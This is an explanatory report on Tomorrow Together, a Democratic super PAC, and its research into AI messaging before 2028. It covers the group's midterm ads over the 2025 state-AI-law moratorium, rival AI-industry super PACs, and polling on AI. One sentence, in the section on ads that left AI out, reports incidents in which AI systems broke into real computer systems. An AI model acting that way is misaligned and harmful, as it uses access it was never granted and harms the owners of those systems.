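# Tomorrow Together and its research on how Democrats should talk to voters about AI before 2028

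## The group, its research plan and the vote it campaigned on

Tomorrow Together is a Democratic political group that campaigns for tighter rules on artificial intelligence and the data centers that run it. Party strategists Rob Flaherty and Karthik Ganapathy founded it in September 2026. In that autumn's midterm elections, it spent $6.5 million supporting candidates who want more regulation. On November 13, ten days after the vote, it announced a research effort, with an initial budget of $1.1 million, on how to talk with voters about AI before the 2028 presidential election.

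The fullest account of the plan is ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026), a dispatch by Nicholas Riccardi of the Associated Press (AP). The group announced the plan as Democrats met in Denver for What's Next, a two-day conference where they celebrated their midterm wins and began to plan for the next presidential race. Maddie Kriger, the group's chief program officer, gave two reasons for the work. She called getting the issue right "critical to winning people's votes". She also thinks the next year could bring "more and worse AI incidents", and wants the group to be able to help people and take action if it does, though she did not say what action.

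The two aims require different research. The group has two years to compare arguments for 2028 and can discard most of them. An incident could happen at any time, and polls taken when little is happening may not predict what voters think the week after one. The opening budget, about a sixth of what the group spent on the midterms, has to cover both aims.

Flaherty and Ganapathy come from different parts of the Democratic Party. Flaherty ran digital strategy for President Joe Biden, and Ganapathy was communications director for Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. Flaherty was also deputy manager of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Before the launch, he argued in a New York Times op-ed that AI would define the 2028 elections and that Democrats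 were not ready for it, according to AlterNet's *Democrats ignoring 'biggest political issue' of 2028 race*. The founders want to show their party that a populist stance against the technology industry wins votes, while some of the party's largest donors have funded groups that favor lighter rules. "It's as much an experiment as it is an ad buy," Flaherty told Politico of the group's first advertising campaign. The research announced in November gives the group more time to study the same question.

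Both founders already think Democrats have the better side of the issue. In Denver, Flaherty said that AI had been "a jump ball" at the start of the election cycle, when voters did not know which party to trust, and that President Donald Trump's opposition to regulation had since given Democrats the lead. David Shor, a prominent Democratic data analyst, told the conference that AI was a rare issue on which voters of both parties embrace regulation. If they are right, the researchers don't need to study which side to take. But voters who favor regulation may still choose a candidate based on grocery prices. People also have several separate complaints about AI, including lost jobs, nearby data centers, chatbots that talk to children, and catastrophe, and a campaign has to decide which to spend money on.

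### What the group has not disclosed

An outsider cannot yet judge the plan, because the group announced a subject and a sum without a method. In the account that ABC News carried, Kriger does not say whether the work will consist of polls, focus groups or randomized experiments, which firms will do it, or when they will finish. The group named no donors for the research and made no promise to publish the results. (The same dispatch twice calls the group "Together Tomorrow", which may mislead anyone searching for its records. The name is Tomorrow Together.)

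The American Innovation Policy Forum, another Democratic effort aimed at 2028, was a little more forthcoming. Alumni of the Obama and Biden administrations started it in July to define a center-left position on AI. They said they would hold listening sessions around the country and take what they heard back to Washington, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). Such sessions can bring up worries that no pollster thought to ask about, but they cannot show whether an argument changes votes, which Tomorrow Together says it needs to know.

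Some of the missing facts may still come out because Tomorrow Together is a super PAC. A political action committee, or PAC, collects money to influence elections, and an ordinary one faces limits on what each donor may give it and on what it may give a candidate. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums, which ArcaMax, a news syndicator, traces to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, uses the official term in the title of its table *Independent Expenditure-Only Political Committees (Super PACs)* (2025). An independent expenditure is money spent to support or oppose a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. Tomorrow Together could therefore buy television time to attack a Republican congressman, but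 it could not ask his Democratic opponent what the ad should say.

The same restriction affects how the group can share its research. Private polling has a market value, so a committee that gives it to a federal candidate is generally making a contribution, which a super PAC may not make. If the group wants the 2028 candidates to use its findings, the simplest lawful way is to publish them.

Super PACs disclose their spending faster than their income. Shortly before an election, they must report independent expenditures within 24 or 48 hours, but the reports that name donors are due later. Armchair Lehigh Valley's *PAC that spent $1.7 million in PA-7 Democratic primary may have violated* describes a committee, Lead Left, that registered in late April and spent heavily in a Pennsylvania congressional primary. Its next report of income was not due until after the vote. Federal committees must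 also file a report within thirty days after a general election. In 2026 that report was due on December 3, and Tomorrow Together's should name the people who gave during the last weeks of the campaign.

Those reports also list the firms that a committee pays, so a pollster or testing company could appear in the group's filings, though a listed name may reveal little. In May, the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that two pro-industry super PACs had routed payments through shell companies to hide how they were spending the money (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). The research money might also never pass through the super PAC, since political networks often keep a nonprofit beside the committee that buys the ads. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) described this arrangement at Public First, a network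 that favors regulation, where the AI company Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions of dollars on the condition that none of it go to elections. The AP dispatch does not say which legal entity will pay for Tomorrow Together's research. If a nonprofit pays, the public might never learn who the donors and contractors are.

### The 2025 moratorium

Tomorrow Together built its first ads around a vote on preemption, in which federal law overrides or blocks state law. The US Constitution ranks federal law above state law, so Congress can displace state rules by saying so in a statute, and courts can also find a state law preempted because it conflicts with a federal one. Congress can set a federal standard as a ceiling, which states may not exceed, or as a floor, which they may exceed but not go below. A moratorium goes further than either, since it stops states from regulating and puts no federal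 rule in place of theirs.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, the vehicle for Trump's tax cuts, that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. A backlash followed in both parties. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and even its chief sponsor, Ted Cruz of Texas, voted to remove it (Curi 2026, *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*). Two days later the House gave the bill final passage without the moratorium.

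More than a year after the May vote, the group used it against four Republican incumbents in competitive districts: Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania and Tom Barrett of Michigan. It chose the subject because polls by Workbench Strategy, a firm it had hired, found that voters in the four districts were more concerned about efforts to block state AI rules than about disputes over data centers. Until then, preemption of state AI rules had been a topic for specialists.

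All four men voted for the bill, but it was a whole package of taxes and spending, so their votes are weak evidence of what any of them thought about one clause on AI. The claim that a congressman voted to block state AI laws is true but leaves out most of the context. Both parties commonly make claims like this, and there is a fair argument for doing so, since legislators answer for everything in the bills they pass.

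The Senate voted on the moratorium alone, but Cruz's vote suggests that opposition to preemption was weaker than the near-unanimous count implies. Cruz had sponsored the moratorium and voted to strike it, probably because he had counted the votes rather than changed his mind, and other senators may have joined the winning side for the same reason. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November 2025 Republican lawmakers were again seeking support for language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. The lopsided count also made the charge harder to bring against senators. In late October the group put $2.5 million into ads against Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to Gold (2026) in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*. Only one senator had voted to keep the moratorium,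 so at least one of the two had not.

### One national rule or many state laws

Republicans defended the moratorium as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws that could slow innovation. The concern is that a developer usually offers the same AI model across the whole country, so different state duties would force it either to keep track of all of them or to build to the strictest, which would in effect let one legislature write the rules for everyone. Large companies can absorb the legal cost more easily than small ones.

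Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include OpenAI's president and AI investors, also argues against a fragmented, state-by-state approach, a position compatible with strict national regulation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the super PAC endorsed three House Democrats who had each said that AI needs regulating, for reasons ranging from privacy to the environment.

Defenders of state laws reply that those laws already protect people. In April, The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, and 13 other organizations asked Democratic members of Congress to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement. The Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026) argues that the kind of preemption the super PAC supports would ban state laws that shield children and teenagers from dangerous AI products. Tomorrow Together made a similar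 case in some of its ads, which warned about chatbots and children and then blamed the Republicans for blocking state safety laws.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether each side expects Congress to pass a serious federal AI law soon. The argument against a patchwork of state laws supports a national standard, which the 2025 moratorium did not contain. Pausing state AI laws would sacrifice little if Congress soon passed a federal one, but if it passed nothing, Americans would lose most of their AI-specific rules for ten years. Neither expectation was foolish in 2025, but because the moratorium came with no federal law, the public would have had to trust Congress to write one.

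States can also weaken their own AI laws without Congress acting. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department later sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

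### Preemption from the Senate vote to December 2026

After the Senate vote, the Trump administration pursued the same goal without Congress. An executive order of December 11, 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband program. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission requested comment on a proposed statement under which a law like Colorado's would be preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, has argued throughout that neither the president nor an agency has the power to cancel state laws. Broadband Breakfast noted that, as of late November, none of the administration's measures was a statute and it was unclear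 whether a court would rule on them before Congress acted.

The leading proposal in Congress is bipartisan. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June that would have preempted state AI laws for three years. It would also have written existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than the administration's efforts. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors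 and their rules for the businesses and people who use AI.

On November 19, six days after Tomorrow Together announced its research, Trahan called for the bill to set a floor instead, so that any state law more protective than the federal one would survive. Someone would then have to decide which state laws are more protective, and that decision could matter as much as the floor itself. After Democrats take control of the House in January, a Democratic candidate who attacks Republicans for blocking state AI laws may have to explain how a preemption bill from their own party differs.

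## The $6.5 million ad campaign and the other AI money in the midterms

Tomorrow Together spent its $6.5 million on two advertising campaigns, both against Republicans. On October 13 it announced $4 million for ads against four House members who had voted for the budget bill. Ten days later it announced $2.5 million for ads against Husted and Marshall. Curi reported the House campaign again on October 29, with the same targets and budget, but a second $4 million would have exceeded the group's stated total.

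The two announced campaigns account for the whole $6.5 million and both targeted Republicans, so although the AP dispatch on ABC News describes the money as spent "on behalf of candidates" who want more regulation, Democrats probably benefited only through attacks on their opponents. FEC filings can show whether any of the money went to ads supporting Democrats, because a committee must report which candidate each independent expenditure supports or opposes. Press accounts do not name Tomorrow Together's donors. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups that spent money on AI politics, lists donors to a similar super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, but lists only the founders of Tomorrow Together.

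These are modest sums for congressional races. Split evenly, the House money would come to $1 million a district, while all sides together often spend tens of millions on a close House seat. The Senate ad campaign became public only eleven days before the election, when some people had already voted.

### The ads against the House members

The group used several fears about AI to make one accusation, and according to Raw Story, the ads closed with the line "Lining their pockets, emptying yours." In some ads, the group warned that AI chatbots could leave children "groomed" and "manipulated", and blamed the targeted Republican for blocking state safety laws. In others, it tied the members' votes to data centers, job losses and "the end of the world".

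That line turns all of these fears into a complaint about money. Viewers can understand that a congressman has sided with rich companies at their expense without knowing what preemption is. The line also lets the group talk about catastrophe without asking voters to think about it for long. Shor, the data analyst, had told Politico that fears of catastrophic harm from AI had jumped, and that the first politicians able to speak in a "sci-fi register" would benefit. The group tried that register in a few House districts, alongside more familiar complaints about jobs and children.

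Flaherty called the campaign an experiment, but if a district's voters saw ads on chatbots, data centers and the end of the world in the same three weeks, the group cannot tell from the vote there which ads mattered.

### A vote on one clause of a large bill

The moratorium was one clause of a large budget bill, and some members may not have known it was there. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said in June 2025 that she had missed the clause and would have voted against the bill if she had known about it. All four of the group's targets voted for the bill with the moratorium and again in July for the final version without it, so AI probably had little to do with either vote.

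The case for the attack rests on how close the first vote was. The House passed the May version by 215 votes to 214, so any one of the four could have demanded that the leadership drop the moratorium. Other Republicans, from New York and other high-tax states, used the narrow margin to win a larger deduction for state and local taxes. A congressman with that much bargaining power bears some responsibility for a clause he lets through, even if he never cared about it.

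The link from that vote to the harms in the ads is weaker. The ten-year ban would have stopped states from enforcing many of their chatbot rules, but the Senate removed it before it could take effect. It is therefore accurate to say "voted to block" but not "blocked," and no child was harmed by a chatbot because of this vote.

The group needed a different charge against the senators, since only Thom Tillis of North Carolina had voted to keep the moratorium. Husted could be criticized for who was supporting him. Curi (2026) noted in *Three midterm tests of AI's political influence* that Elon Musk's America PAC had spent money in his favor.

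The founders defended their campaign mainly by pointing to public opinion. Ganapathy told Politico that Republicans were "on the wrong side of an 80-20 issue" and that attacking the heads of large technology companies carried "zero risk". Whether that was true depended largely on how the industry's super PACs spent their money.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Two networks of super PACs had been spending on AI politics for months before Tomorrow Together existed. Leading the Future, which opposes a patchwork of state rules, started in August 2025. Koltai (2026) reports in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, a Bellingcat investigation, that FEC filings show it received $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; his wife, Anna; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; and the firm's founders. Leading the Future's backers argue that AI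 will bring abundance, and that regulation protects established companies and helps China.

Leading the Future passes most of its money to other committees. It gave $20 million to Think Big, which advertises to Democratic voters, and another $20 million to American Mission, which advertises to Republicans. Adding up the committees' filings can therefore count the same money twice, once as a transfer and again as ad spending.

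Public First formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. A nonprofit, Public First Action, funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $40 million, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First PAC. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave that PAC more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

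The network wants both parties to support binding rules for the companies that build the most advanced models. In July it announced a $15 million effort to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Public First and Tomorrow Together both favor regulation, but Public First needs Republican allies, while Tomorrow Together wants voters to see regulation as a reason to elect Democrats.

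Sledge reported that Anthropic barred Public First from spending the company's money on elections, yet Koltai's figures show that the nonprofit passed about $24 million to its three super PACs. Both can be true if other donors supplied that money, or if the condition covered only some of Anthropic's gifts. The nonprofit does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

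The side that favors AI regulation started with less money but spent more on the midterms than the side that opposes it. Gage put spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million by November 6, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that want stronger rules. Tomorrow Together's $6.5 million is about 9 percent of the total. The industry figure is probably a little low, because *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) had already put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million in mid-October. Adding a few million dollars would still leave the industry side well behind.

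Gage took the totals from a database run by the newsletter Transformer. The database covers a chosen set of committees with known ties to the AI industry, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, so the totals depend on which groups the editors include. The total for AI-focused committees leaves out most of the more than $400 million that Musk gave. Musk controls an AI company and was by far the largest donor of the midterms. The committees' total is also small compared with the more than $11 billion that Koltai reports for political advertising in the 2026 cycle.

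Some critics reject the division into two sides. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies and their leading figures, grouping Anthropic with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. On this view, a company that pays to elect supporters of regulation is still trying to choose its own regulators. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in what the rules say, but the two networks backed opposing policies and, in their one large direct contest, opposing sides.

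### The Bores primary and the retreat from contested races

That contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate in the 12th district, Alex Bores. Bores, a state assemblyman who once worked for the data company Palantir, had helped pass one of the strongest state AI laws and campaigned on it. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, dismissed him as a "random legislator" whose efforts would "make us lose to China", according to Common Dreams.

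Bores lost to Micah Lasher, though more AI money went to supporting him than opposing him. Hashim and Irwin put Leading the Future's spending against Bores at $8.2 million. If that matches Sledge's count, Public First's side spent about $13 million supporting him. Neither network got much for its money. Leading the Future defeated the candidate it most wanted to stop, but Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

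A campaign like the one against Bores can still succeed as a warning to other politicians. Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry funded in 2024, set the precedent by raising a very large sum and spending some of it to punish a few opponents. But Leading the Future spent little on attacks after June. By July it had spent $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans, according to Citation Needed, so nearly all of its attack money had gone against Bores. That partly supports Ganapathy's remark about "zero risk", at least for Democrats running in the fall.

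Sledge matched FEC records against independent ratings of each race and found that, by late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by October 26 and still held $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. That $7.4 million plus the two networks' primary spending comes to about $58 million, 5 percent of which is about $3 million. Tomorrow Together spent more than twice that on its six races.

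Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Money troubles may also have contributed. Brockman took back a $25 million donation in September after OpenAI staff protested, and Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter.

Part of the retreat has a less dramatic explanation. In a safe seat, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, and few people vote in it, so a donor who cares about one policy gets more for a dollar there. A network that wants friends in both parties also has good reason to stay out of the races that decide which party controls the House. Some of Leading the Future's fall spending looks like an attempt to win over politicians who are not already allies. It spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the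 AI Kill Switch Act.

The network entered three competitive general election races and spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Gage found $3.2 million of spending for Graham in FEC records, while press reports put it at $4.8 million. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Graham lost.

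### Ads that left AI out

Most of this money bought ads about subjects other than AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the two networks' ads often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded an ad in Utah that praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", and one in Texas that called Chris Gober, a Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also backed candidates from both parties in Texas, running ads friendly to Trump for a Republican and ads critical of him for a Democrat. Koltai gives no percentage for the ads that left AI out, but Curi reached a similar judgment about the networks' television and digital ads in nearly 50 races.

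The Texas Tribune (2026) pointed out that committee names like Jobs and Democracy PAC didn't indicate a connection to AI. Viewers therefore had little chance of guessing who had paid for the ads.

Single-issue donors commonly work this way, choosing a candidate for his position on their issue and then advertising whatever is likely to get him elected. Leading the Future had an obvious reason not to mention AI, since voters were turning against the industry that year. Because most voters never heard a message about AI, a win or loss by one of these candidates is little evidence of how well AI works as a campaign message.

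Public First's silence about AI is harder to explain. Public First wanted regulation, which was popular, and could afford good polling. If ads about AI were the best way to win votes, it should have run many of them. Perhaps its strategists found that other subjects worked better, which would count against the theory of Tomorrow Together's founders.

Timing may partly explain this, since the networks spent most of their money in the spring and early summer, before several widely reported incidents in which AI systems broke into real computer systems. Public First's Republican candidates also had reason to avoid a subject on which they disagreed with Trump. Neither point explains why Public First's ads for Democrats, including those it ran in the fall, usually avoided AI too.

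### Guardrails Alliance

One other super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, ran ads about the AI industry itself. Democratic organizers founded it with the support of tech workers, and its donors include AI company employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. It wants stronger safety rules and protections for workers, and aims to make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates who benefit from it.

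In October, Guardrails Alliance said it would spend $1.2 million on digital, YouTube and streaming television ads, its first in a general election. Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the ads would target three candidates whom Leading the Future had supported: the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whose opponent, Angela Gonzales-Torres, was a democratic socialist. Guardrails Alliance later added two more Republicans, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Husted, whom Tomorrow Together was already attacking.

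Gage puts both groups in a faction of "AI populists", who think the main problem is who controls AI, but the groups choose their opponents differently. Tomorrow Together attacked only Republicans, and in the House races it relied on a vote on a measure that every Democrat had opposed. Guardrails Alliance targeted candidates with industry backing and was willing to oppose a Democrat.

That difference could matter in 2028, when Democrats will hold a primary before the general election. Attacking a candidate over the moratorium is of little use in a Democratic primary, but an attack over industry money works in both elections. It could also embarrass the party, because Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor, gave money to Leading the Future. He later regretted it, according to one of his staff.

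### The Tech Oversight Project's count

Many campaigns brought up technology companies without help from either group. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races in which at least one campaign ran ads on what it calls "tech accountability": 100 for the House, 17 for the Senate and 19 for governor. It found that 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones used such ads. It reports that Democrats and their allies ran only two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024.

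Staff searched the captions of broadcast television and radio from July 1 to October 30, 2026, for certain terms near a "paid for by" disclaimer. The listed terms are "data center", "big tech", "tech giant", "surveillance", "online safety", "kids online" and "children online", along with close variants and "similar phrases". They do not include "AI" or "artificial intelligence", so an ad about AI replacing office workers might not count. Despite its title, the study therefore mostly tracks ads about technology companies and their data centers.

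The count could be too low or too high. It may miss some races because the monitoring service does not cover every station or record streaming television, and Google's library of political ads cannot be searched by keyword. It may also include some races by mistake, because a word like "surveillance" also appears in ads about police or the border. Staff reviewed each match, which should have removed most of those ads, but the review depended on their judgment.

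The ratio between the parties, more than four to one, is less certain than the total. Staff searching the online libraries prioritized candidates and prominent committees, and the two committees they name, End Citizens United and the League of Conservation Voters, usually help Democrats. A search that starts with one party's allies will tend to find more of that party's ads. A gap this wide probably reflects a real difference, but its exact size is uncertain.

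The most common ads linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Mary Peltola, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Alaska, said data centers were pushing up Alaskans' bills. In Ohio, House Majority PAC, which supports Democrats, attacked Representative Mike Turner for backing the same budget bill that Tomorrow Together used in its ads. The PAC focused on data center construction rather than state AI laws.

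The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that wants Democrats to take a hard line on the industry, argues that campaigns poll and test a message carefully before paying to broadcast it. It therefore calls it "profound and decisive" that more than 130 campaigns independently made the same choice. Its own figures put the number of Democratic campaigns at 125.

The campaigns were probably less independent than the argument requires. Campaigns in one party share consultants, read the same memos and copy ads that seem to be working elsewhere. They also do not always wait for conclusive results. Flaherty, for example, described his own ads as an experiment. A single ad was also enough for a race to be counted, whether the campaign ran it for months or for a weekend.

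Even a perfect count would measure only how many campaigns used the message, not whether it won votes. The message's popularity in close races makes its effect harder to measure. The Tech Oversight Project found such ads in 86 percent of the Senate races that the Cook Political Report rated toss-ups and in every toss-up race for governor, so there is no toss-up governor's race without the ads to compare with the others.

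## What polls found about voters and AI before the election

Tomorrow Together's founders based their confidence largely on polling, some of which the group had paid for. Polls can measure three things about an issue, and campaigns often confuse them. Agreement is the share of people who favor a policy. Issue trust is which party people think would handle the issue better, usually given as a lead in percentage points. Salience is how much the issue affects their choice of candidate. Ganapathy's "80-20" remark was about agreement, and Flaherty's claim that Democrats now have the lead was about issue trust. A party can support a popular policy and be more trusted on the issue but still gain few votes if salience is low.

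Suppose 1,000 voters are evenly split between a Democrat who wants to regulate AI and a Republican who does not. Among the Democrat's supporters, 450 favor regulation and 50 oppose it. Among the Republican's, 350 favor it and 150 oppose it. Overall, voters favor regulation by 800 to 200, a margin of 60 points. Only those who disagree with their own candidate have a reason to switch, and suppose 2 percent of them care enough about AI to do so. The Democrat gains 7 votes and loses 1, winning by 506 to 494, a lead of only 1.2 points.

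A lead that small can decide a close House race, but the example assumes that everyone knows where both candidates stand. If only half of them know, the lead falls to 0.6 points. Opponents of regulation may also care more than its supporters do. If 10 percent of the Democrat's 50 dissenters switch instead of 2 percent, the Democrat loses 5 votes instead of 1 and wins by only 502 to 498. Ads can tell voters where the candidates stand and may make them care more, but persuading people that regulation is a good idea can gain little when 80 percent already agree.

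### The Workbench surveys

Workbench Strategy surveyed voters in the four House districts where Tomorrow Together ran its ads. Voters there trusted Democrats over Republicans to hold AI executives accountable by seven to ten points, Curi reported from data the group shared exclusively with Axios. Majorities in all four districts said a candidate's position on AI mattered to their vote. Voters also broadly supported making data centers cover utility costs and holding AI companies liable for harm.

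The press accounts don't include sample sizes, interview dates or question wording, and the group does not appear to have published them. Politico described some of the group's polling on October 13, so at least part of it was finished by then. If Workbench interviewed 400 people in each district, which is common for a district poll, a seven-point lead in one district would have a margin of error of more than eight points. But similar leads in four districts are much less likely to be due to chance than a lead in one, so the Democratic advantage on this question was probably real.

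The question was narrow, though. Voters have long associated Democrats with regulating corporations, so asking who would hold executives accountable favors the party more than asking who would handle AI better. Curi described a shift in sentiment from earlier national polls in which people were unsure whom to trust, but the difference could just as easily come from the question or the districts.

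The finding that led the group to campaign on preemption is also hard to interpret. Curi wrote that blocking state rules concerned voters more than data centers did, while Raw Story, summarizing Politico, wrote that blocking state rules was more unpopular than data centers. People can dislike a policy without worrying about it. A district-wide average can also hide how strongly people who live near a data center feel about it.

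### Whether regulation is an 80-20 issue

Some polls do show a split of about 80 to 20. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), reports that 81 percent of voters in toss-up House districts favored regulatory guardrails and 8 percent favored no regulation. AIPI sponsored the poll and campaigns for such rules, but Fox News, which has no such stake, got a similar result. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reported that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

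The majority shrinks when the question is about what government should do. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September that 64 percent of likely voters said government needs to regulate AI, while 26 percent said it should stay out of the way and let the free market decide. That 38-point lead is still very large by the standards of American politics. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Ganapathy exaggerated somewhat but was right about which side most voters take.

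None of these questions covered preemption, the charge in the group's ads. A voter can want AI regulated and prefer that Congress do it, and the Fox poll found little agreement on who should regulate. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 67 percent of respondents had little or no confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI, according to University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. That distrust might make people want to keep state laws, or it might make them doubt any politician who promises to regulate AI. The published Workbench results do not establish which reaction is more common.

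Supporting rules for AI is also different from disliking the technology. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that in early October, 46 percent of Americans viewed AI favorably and 45 percent unfavorably, and 56 percent used it every week. Flaherty, by contrast, told Politico, with an expletive, "Voters hate this." Navigator is a polling project that advises progressives, so it had no obvious reason to make the industry look good. Two-thirds of respondents found AI's promise for medicine appealing, while three-quarters worried about criminals and other bad actors using it for things like cyberattacks.

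Worry about the pace of AI was high all year and did not clearly grow. In February, 63 percent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. In late September, after company leaders had themselves called for a slowdown, the figure was 64 percent in a poll by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

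But the parties may have moved apart. In a poll taken around the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll four months later, the figures were 76 percent and 54 percent. Navigator found that Republicans' views of AI became much more favorable between September and October, after Trump had spoken against slowing it down. These polls come from different pollsters, and the monthly figures for one party are noisy. But if Republican voters are following Trump on AI, the bipartisan majority that Shor described in Denver could shrink before 2028.

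### Which party voters trusted

Flaherty's account of an undecided electorate at the start of the cycle is well supported. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken from late February to early March, found that voters trusted neither party to handle AI adequately. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported that Democrats led by 51 to 46 percent in an April Fox News poll, a difference within the margin of error.

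Polls from September and October differ on whether Democrats then took the lead. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans led 42 to 40 percent, again within the margin of error. Two weeks later, Democrats led by 13 points among registered voters in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Rasmussen also reported a significant Democratic advantage, and Navigator had Democrats ahead by nine points, but AP-NORC found the parties almost level.

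| Poll | When | Democrats | Republicans | Chose neither party, both or no answer | Democrats' share of those who chose a party | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | April 17–20 | 51% | 46% | 3% | 53% | Balara |
| New York Times/Siena | Published September 15 | 40% | 42% | 18% | 49% | Rothschild |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 23% | 21% | 56% | 52% | Labow |
| Quinnipiac | Published September 29 | 42% | 29% | 29% | 59% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
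| Navigator | October 1–5 | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% | Navigator Research |

Much of the variation comes from the answer choices. Fox's question left only 3 percent without a party, which suggests that respondents had to choose. AP-NORC let people say that they trusted neither party, which 39 percent did, or both equally, which nearly 20 percent did. The gap between Fox's 51 percent and AP-NORC's 23 percent is therefore not evidence that Democrats lost ground over the summer. The polls are easier to compare when counting only people who chose a party. On that measure, Democrats had 53 percent in April and between 49 and 59 percent in the fall. They may have gained, but the table can't confirm it because no pollster has both a spring and a fall result from the same question.

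In the fall of 2026, Democrats led on nearly everything else as well as AI. Quinnipiac's respondents preferred Democratic control of the House by 51 to 39 percent, a 12-point margin that nearly matched the party's 13-point lead on AI. YouGov's *Democrats' 8-point lead with registered voters, inflation importance hits new high* (2026) covers four days of Navigator's survey period, and Navigator found the party ahead on AI by nine points. Many people who know little about either party's AI policy probably named the party they already planned to vote for. If so, the party's popularity produced its lead on AI.

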